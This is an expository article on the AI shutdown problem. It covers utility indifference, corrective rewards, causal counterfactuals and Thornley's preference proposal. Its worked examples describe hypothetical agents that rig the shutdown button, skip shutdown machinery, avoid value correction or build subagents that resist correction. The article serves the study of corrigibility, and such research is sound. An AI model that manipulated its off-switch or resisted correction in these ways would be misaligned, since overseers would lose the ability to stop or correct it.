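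"At all costs" is a poor answer, they note, because the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. Suppose the agent maximizes its expected U_N plus some weight times the U_S it expects after a press. Any weight above one hundred-millionth is enough to make it choose plan B. Now suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the finished software contains an error that would make the machines ignore the button, and that this risk amounts to an expected loss of 1 unit after a press. With a weight of 1, the agent would give up as much as half a unit for a test that halves the chance of an error. With a weight of 1,000, it would give up as much as 500 units, five times what the project is worth, and would rather abandon the project than accept the risk. Neither U_N nor U_S determines the right weight, so the programmers would have to choose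 it.

Some later work leaves out the fourth desideratum or handles it separately. Thorstad treats the repair and preservation of safety measures as beyond the scope of his paper. He also quotes Thornley's narrower statement of the shutdown problem, which requires only that the agent shut down when somebody presses the button, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The main construction in *Corrigibility Transformation* satisfies the other four desiderata but needs an extension to satisfy the fourth.

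How serious the omission is depends on what counts as shutting down. Carey and Everitt use one variable for the agent's decision to obey and another for the shutdown itself, which is complete only when any subagents have stopped too. An agent that has chosen plan A therefore disobeys the command even if it switches itself off at once. They prove that utility indifference can give people a weak form of control over shutdown, but only under several assumptions. One is that the agent can still obey after taking any first action that best serves its normal goal. Plan A violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the case that worried Soares and colleagues. Carey and Everitt conclude that indifferent agents do not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may therefore build subagents that resist correction. They consider a later variant, causal indifference, better on this point because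 it requires only that some course of action leaves shutdown possible.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in a workshop volume in February 2026, similarly concludes that indifference removes some shutdown incentives but fails to ensure "honesty or inheritance", where inheritance means that new agents also respect shutdown commands. It proposes giving the agent five utilities, weighted so that the task utility can never outweigh the four safety utilities. One of the safety utilities penalises the agent for changing the probability that the off-switch works, compared with what it would have been had the agent done nothing. The design secures inheritance by definition, because the action that creates a new agent also copies the values into it.

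This ranking makes the agent give up any amount of task utility to avoid tampering with the switch. It doesn't lead to endless checking, because the penalty is already zero when the agent leaves the switch alone. But the penalty applies to changes in both directions, so the agent would also lose utility by repairing a switch that it didn't break.

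## Do later versions of the proposal remove these faults?

Later versions of utility indifference remove the agent's incentive to build the arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The versions that rely on full compensation still give the agent no reason to prepare for a shutdown. Designs based on causal reasoning can give it one, but the agent then acts on the wrong probability that the button will be pressed.

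### Armstrong's rule for changing goals

In 2015 Armstrong extended his method to agents whose makers want to correct their values as well as turn them off. His example is an agent that gives "cake is good" and "death is good" an even chance of being the correct value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which value is correct. It expects the answer to be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5 because each counts at half value. The agent therefore avoids asking.

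Armstrong's rule compensates the agent for changing its mind. Let u be its present goal and v the new one, and let a random event very occasionally block the signal to change, permanently. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility function changes from u + K to

v - E(v | signal gets through) + E(u | signal blocked) + K,

where K is the compensation left over from earlier changes. With U_N as u and U_S as v, this is the shutdown formula from the first section plus K. In the cake example the rule subtracts 1 and adds 1.5, so asking and not asking are both worth 1.5. After the answer the agent still bakes the cake, since the compensation is a constant.

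K lets the makers change the goal more than once. Suppose the agent's prospects improve until it expects 2 from cakes, and a second signal then changes its goal to gardens, from which it expects 40. Its total is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 before the signal and 40 - 40 + 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 after it. Armstrong proves that the agent pursues u alone before a change and v alone afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof requires the achievable utilities to be bounded. K also makes the agent plan as if each change will fail, the fault that remained in his shutdown design.

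### Events the agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish three goals that earlier work had conflated. "Event-dependent rewards" make an agent's goal depend on an event without giving it a motive to change the event's probability. "Effective disbelief" makes an agent behave as if an event could never happen, which *Corrigibility* treats as a fault when the event is shutdown. "Seamless transition" moves an agent from one goal to another, with the agent acting beforehand as if no change were coming.

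The running example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It loses 1 if a human catches it making a mistake with a wristband, and 1 if it asks for ID itself. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. Half the visitors are adults, looks indicate age correctly two times in three, and a human checks one visitor in a hundred. The robot gives wristbands to everyone, because that is worth 0.99 per visitor, while giving them only to people who look old enough is worth about 0.50.

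Wearing a wristband is a riggable event, meaning that the agent can change its probability by its choice of policy. Theorem 13 shows why this matters for effective disbelief. Compare an agent that acts as if an event Z were impossible with one that has accurate beliefs but receives a fixed reward c whenever Z happens. The second agent's expected utility is

P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E(U | not Z).

If no policy can change P(Z), the agent can influence only E(U | not Z). An agent that believes Z is impossible maximises the same quantity, so the two behave alike.

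The two agents may choose differently if they can rig Z. Let Z be a press of the shutdown button in the coin example. Watching the coin is worth 5 to both agents. The arm is worth 10 to the agent that disbelieves in presses, so that agent builds it. The arm is worth 0.5c + 5 to the agent with accurate beliefs. If c is -2, the arm is worth 4 and this agent leaves the coin alone. If c is 2, the arm is worth 6 and this agent builds it.

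Since an agent can usually make a button press more or less likely, designers should apply effective disbelief to something the agent cannot influence, such as Armstrong's blocking event. This prevents rigging, but the agent can still make bad bets. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate disbelief with an agent that dismisses heads as impossible and will bet on tails at any odds.

### Compensation based on what has happened

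For a seamless transition, Armstrong and O'Rourke add a corrective reward to the new goal at the moment of the switch. In the notation used here it is

C(h) = V*(U_N, h) - E(U_S | h).

h is the agent's history up to and including the switch, and V*(U_N, h) is the highest expected value of U_N it could achieve by continuing from that point. C(h) computes the bonus from the world the agent is actually in, rather than from worlds in which nobody pressed the button, as the correction term f in *Corrigibility* does.

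This removes the advantage of the arm. If the arm presses the button after the coin lands tails, the correction makes the press worth 0, because that is what the agent could have expected under U_N from a history containing tails. Heads is still worth 10, so building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. If building the arm reduces utility at all, the agent won't build it.

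The calculation must count the press itself as evidence. Suppose the designers fix the compensation just before the toss, when the agent's prospects are worth 5. Tails followed by a press then pays 5, heads pays 10, and the arm is attractive again:

| Basis for the compensation | Value of watching | Value of building the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds without a press, as in f | 5 | 10 |
| The history just before the toss | 5 | 7.5 |
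| The history including the press | 5 | 5 |

Theorem 17 proves that the agent pursues the old goal before the switch and the new one after it, but it assumes that the switch happens at a fixed time. In the coin example, the agent's own arm determines whether the switch happens. The reasoning still applies because V* averages over everything that might happen next. New information can raise or lower V*, but the agent can't expect to raise it on average by choosing when to receive it. The exception is a U_N that depends on whether the button is pressed, for instance because someone has promised the agent money if it isn't.

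The compensation must also match the agent's own expectations. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities, and advise using the agent's estimates where they differ from the true values. If the designers calculate that a failing project is worth 10 but the agent knows it is worth 2, the agent gets 8 more utility if the button is pressed than if it carries on.

Two of the earlier faults remain. The correction still subtracts E(U_S | h), so the agent still chooses the machinery that ignores the button. The agent also still bets as if its goal won't change. It would accept the businessperson's deal described earlier if the prize depended on it continuing to work after the button was pressed, because V* is calculated as if the agent would keep working and collect the prize.

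The correction is also unstable. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent that deleted it "wouldn't gain or lose any expected reward". They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, by replacing E(U_S | h) with (1 - ε)E(U_S | h) for some small ε. They expect this to make the correction more stable and the agent "likely" to behave as before, but they prove neither.

A small ε would also give the agent a reason to build the shutdown feature. In the earlier example, leaving the feature out saved 0.01 and made a press worth -1,000,000 under U_S. With an even chance of a press and an ε of one ten-millionth, the unsafe plan is worth 99.95 and the safe one 99.99, so the agent builds the feature. But the agent is no longer quite indifferent to a press. If even a safe shutdown is worth -5 under U_S, it would give up a tiny amount to avoid a press, and a larger ε increases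 that amount. The designers would have to choose ε for the same reason they had to choose a weight on shutdown safety in the previous section.

### Bob and the Tower Bridge

Ten years after *Corrigibility*, people still disagreed about whether anyone had solved the problem of switching goals. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe workshops where mathematicians looked for a solution and "nobody came up with a really good idea". The resources use the objection about setbacks, described earlier, to dismiss the latest "clever idea", but a footnote limits the objection to some of the proposed ideas.

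Raemon (2025), who worked on the website for these resources, reposted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. Raemon recalled that in an earlier draft, the writers had said they were confident the problem is hard because of technical intuitions they gained from this research. A commenter replied that Armstrong's utility indifference, with a known change to stop the agent managing the news, "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching the AI's goals at any moment without giving it a motive to control the button.

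In the commenter's example, a man called Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If someone presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, his payment rises by £10 to cover the longer walk. The device calculates this increase from his position and the traffic at that moment, so a press during a traffic jam doesn't restore the time he has already lost. The designers wouldn't need a real device, because they could write the whole schedule of payments into Bob's utility function from the start.

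The commenter is right that Bob therefore has no reason to press the button whenever he has bad luck. But the commenter adds that Bob could take a route one minute longer that passes close to both destinations, but won't "spare even one second" for it. If Alice presses the button, the compensation will make up for the extra distance anyway.

In the resources, solving the narrow problem is not enough. The AI should also keep the code for switching goals and put the same button on any robots it builds. Bob would do neither if it delayed him. The comment received no reply in the thread, so the thread does not show whether the narrow solution was accepted.

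### Causal counterfactuals

A causal counterfactual replaces the conditional expectation that the arm exploits. In the counterfactual, someone sets the button to "unpressed" from outside, whatever the arm does. Causal theorists write this intervention as do(no press). It gives the agent no evidence about the coin, so the probability of heads stays at one half.

Changing only the expectation inside f is not enough. A press after tails would then pay 5, but actual worlds without a press would still all be heads, and the arm would be worth 7.5. The agent has to evaluate both cases by intervention. One way is to give them fixed weights, say one half each, and maximise

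0.5 × E(U_N | do(no press); a1) + 0.5 × E(U_S | do(press); a1).

Now the arm changes neither term, and frightening the programmers doesn't give more weight to the case where the button is pressed. The forum post *Stop button towards a causal solution* proposes a similar idea, training the AI on altered models of the world in which people either always come to object to its behaviour or never do. Acting in a frightening way therefore doesn't change how often they object.

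This formula also makes the agent prepare for a shutdown, since it doesn't subtract U_S. In the machinery example, the unsafe plan scores about -500,000 and the safe one about 50. However, the agent prepares as if the button had a 50% chance of being pressed, even when the true chance is one in a million. It would give up 10 units of normal work to make a shutdown 11 units better, although at the true odds the expected gain is about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Designers could choose better weights, but if the weights followed the true probability as the agent changed it, the agent would again have a motive to manipulate the button.

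Armstrong and O'Rourke consider two other counterfactual methods. One, the "policy counterfactual", makes the agent's goal depend on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. The concert robot would serve people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID, and it can't influence who those people are. But with a shutdown button, the agent would obey a press that would have happened under the default policy and ignore a real press that would not have happened under it. They point out that this method doesn't give people actual control.

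Their "causal counterfactual" keeps that control by relying on rare cases that the agent can't rig. When a human checks a visitor, the wristband always ends up matching the visitor's age. The robot's reward for drinks counts only in those cases. It usually can't tell whether a human has checked, so it acts as if one had. The proof requires the checks to be independent of the reward from drinks, which rules out a side bet on whether a check takes place. They also show that a robot made to disbelieve in unchecked visitors has the same reward except for how much it loses by asking for ID. So the causal method doesn't avoid effective disbelief, at least in this example.

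The forum post *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* aims for a combination of properties that earlier designs could not achieve. The agent should respond to the button, not manipulate it, and want any agents it creates, and any that those create in turn, to do the same. The proposal divides the agent into two subagents that negotiate over what to do. One pursues the normal goal, assuming that an intervention has left the button unpressed, and the other pursues shutdown, assuming that an intervention has pressed it. Unlike an agent with full compensation, the shutdown subagent has a reason to ask for machinery that responds to the button.

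John Wentworth, a co-author of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, argues that using interventions avoids the problem of managing the news. This addresses the arm example but not the bets. Neither subagent considers how likely a press is, so the outcome of their negotiation depends on their bargaining power rather than the true odds. Each will also give away anything in the case it regards as impossible. A commenter on the post objects that an agent that solves the shutdown problem shouldn't have to take bad bets based on false beliefs.

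### Can an indifferent agent bet sensibly?

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, another forum post, concludes that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both "sane pure bets" and "weak indifference". The first restricts the agent's preferences between actions that leave the probability of shutdown the same. The post describes the second as necessary, but not sufficient, for an agent to be robustly indifferent to shutdown. If that is right, stronger forms of indifference also conflict with sane pure bets.

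A simple example, which is not part of the post's proof, shows the conflict. Suppose an agent values a press and no press at 10 each, and can take the earlier bet, which gains 1 without a press and loses 1,000 with one. If the agent counts both the gain and the loss, the bet makes no press worth 11 and a press worth -990. When a press is as likely as not, the agent will refuse the bet. If its makers have already placed the bet for it, it will try to prevent a press. If compensation raises the -990 to 11, as f does, the agent stays indifferent to a press and takes the bet.

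An agent with the corrective reward refuses this bet because its history after a press would include the loss. But if it already held the bet, it would no longer be indifferent. Its designers might accept that if they could prevent anyone from giving the agent a stake in the button, but this would be hard to guarantee for an agent that makes contracts with other people.

Thornley's 2025 proposal changes the agent's preferences instead of compensating it. He would train the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST). It can prefer one way of spending five days before shutdown to another, but has no preference between shutdown after five days and shutdown after ten. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths, and he argues that this keeps it both useful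 and possible to shut down. The agent therefore also ignores the chance of shutdown, but it doesn't treat that chance as zero. It can still care how things go if shutdown comes early, which could give it a reason to prepare. Whether it would build the arm depends on how it estimates its prospects at each length. If it uses ordinary conditional expectations, an arm that ends every unlucky run early would still make the long runs look better.
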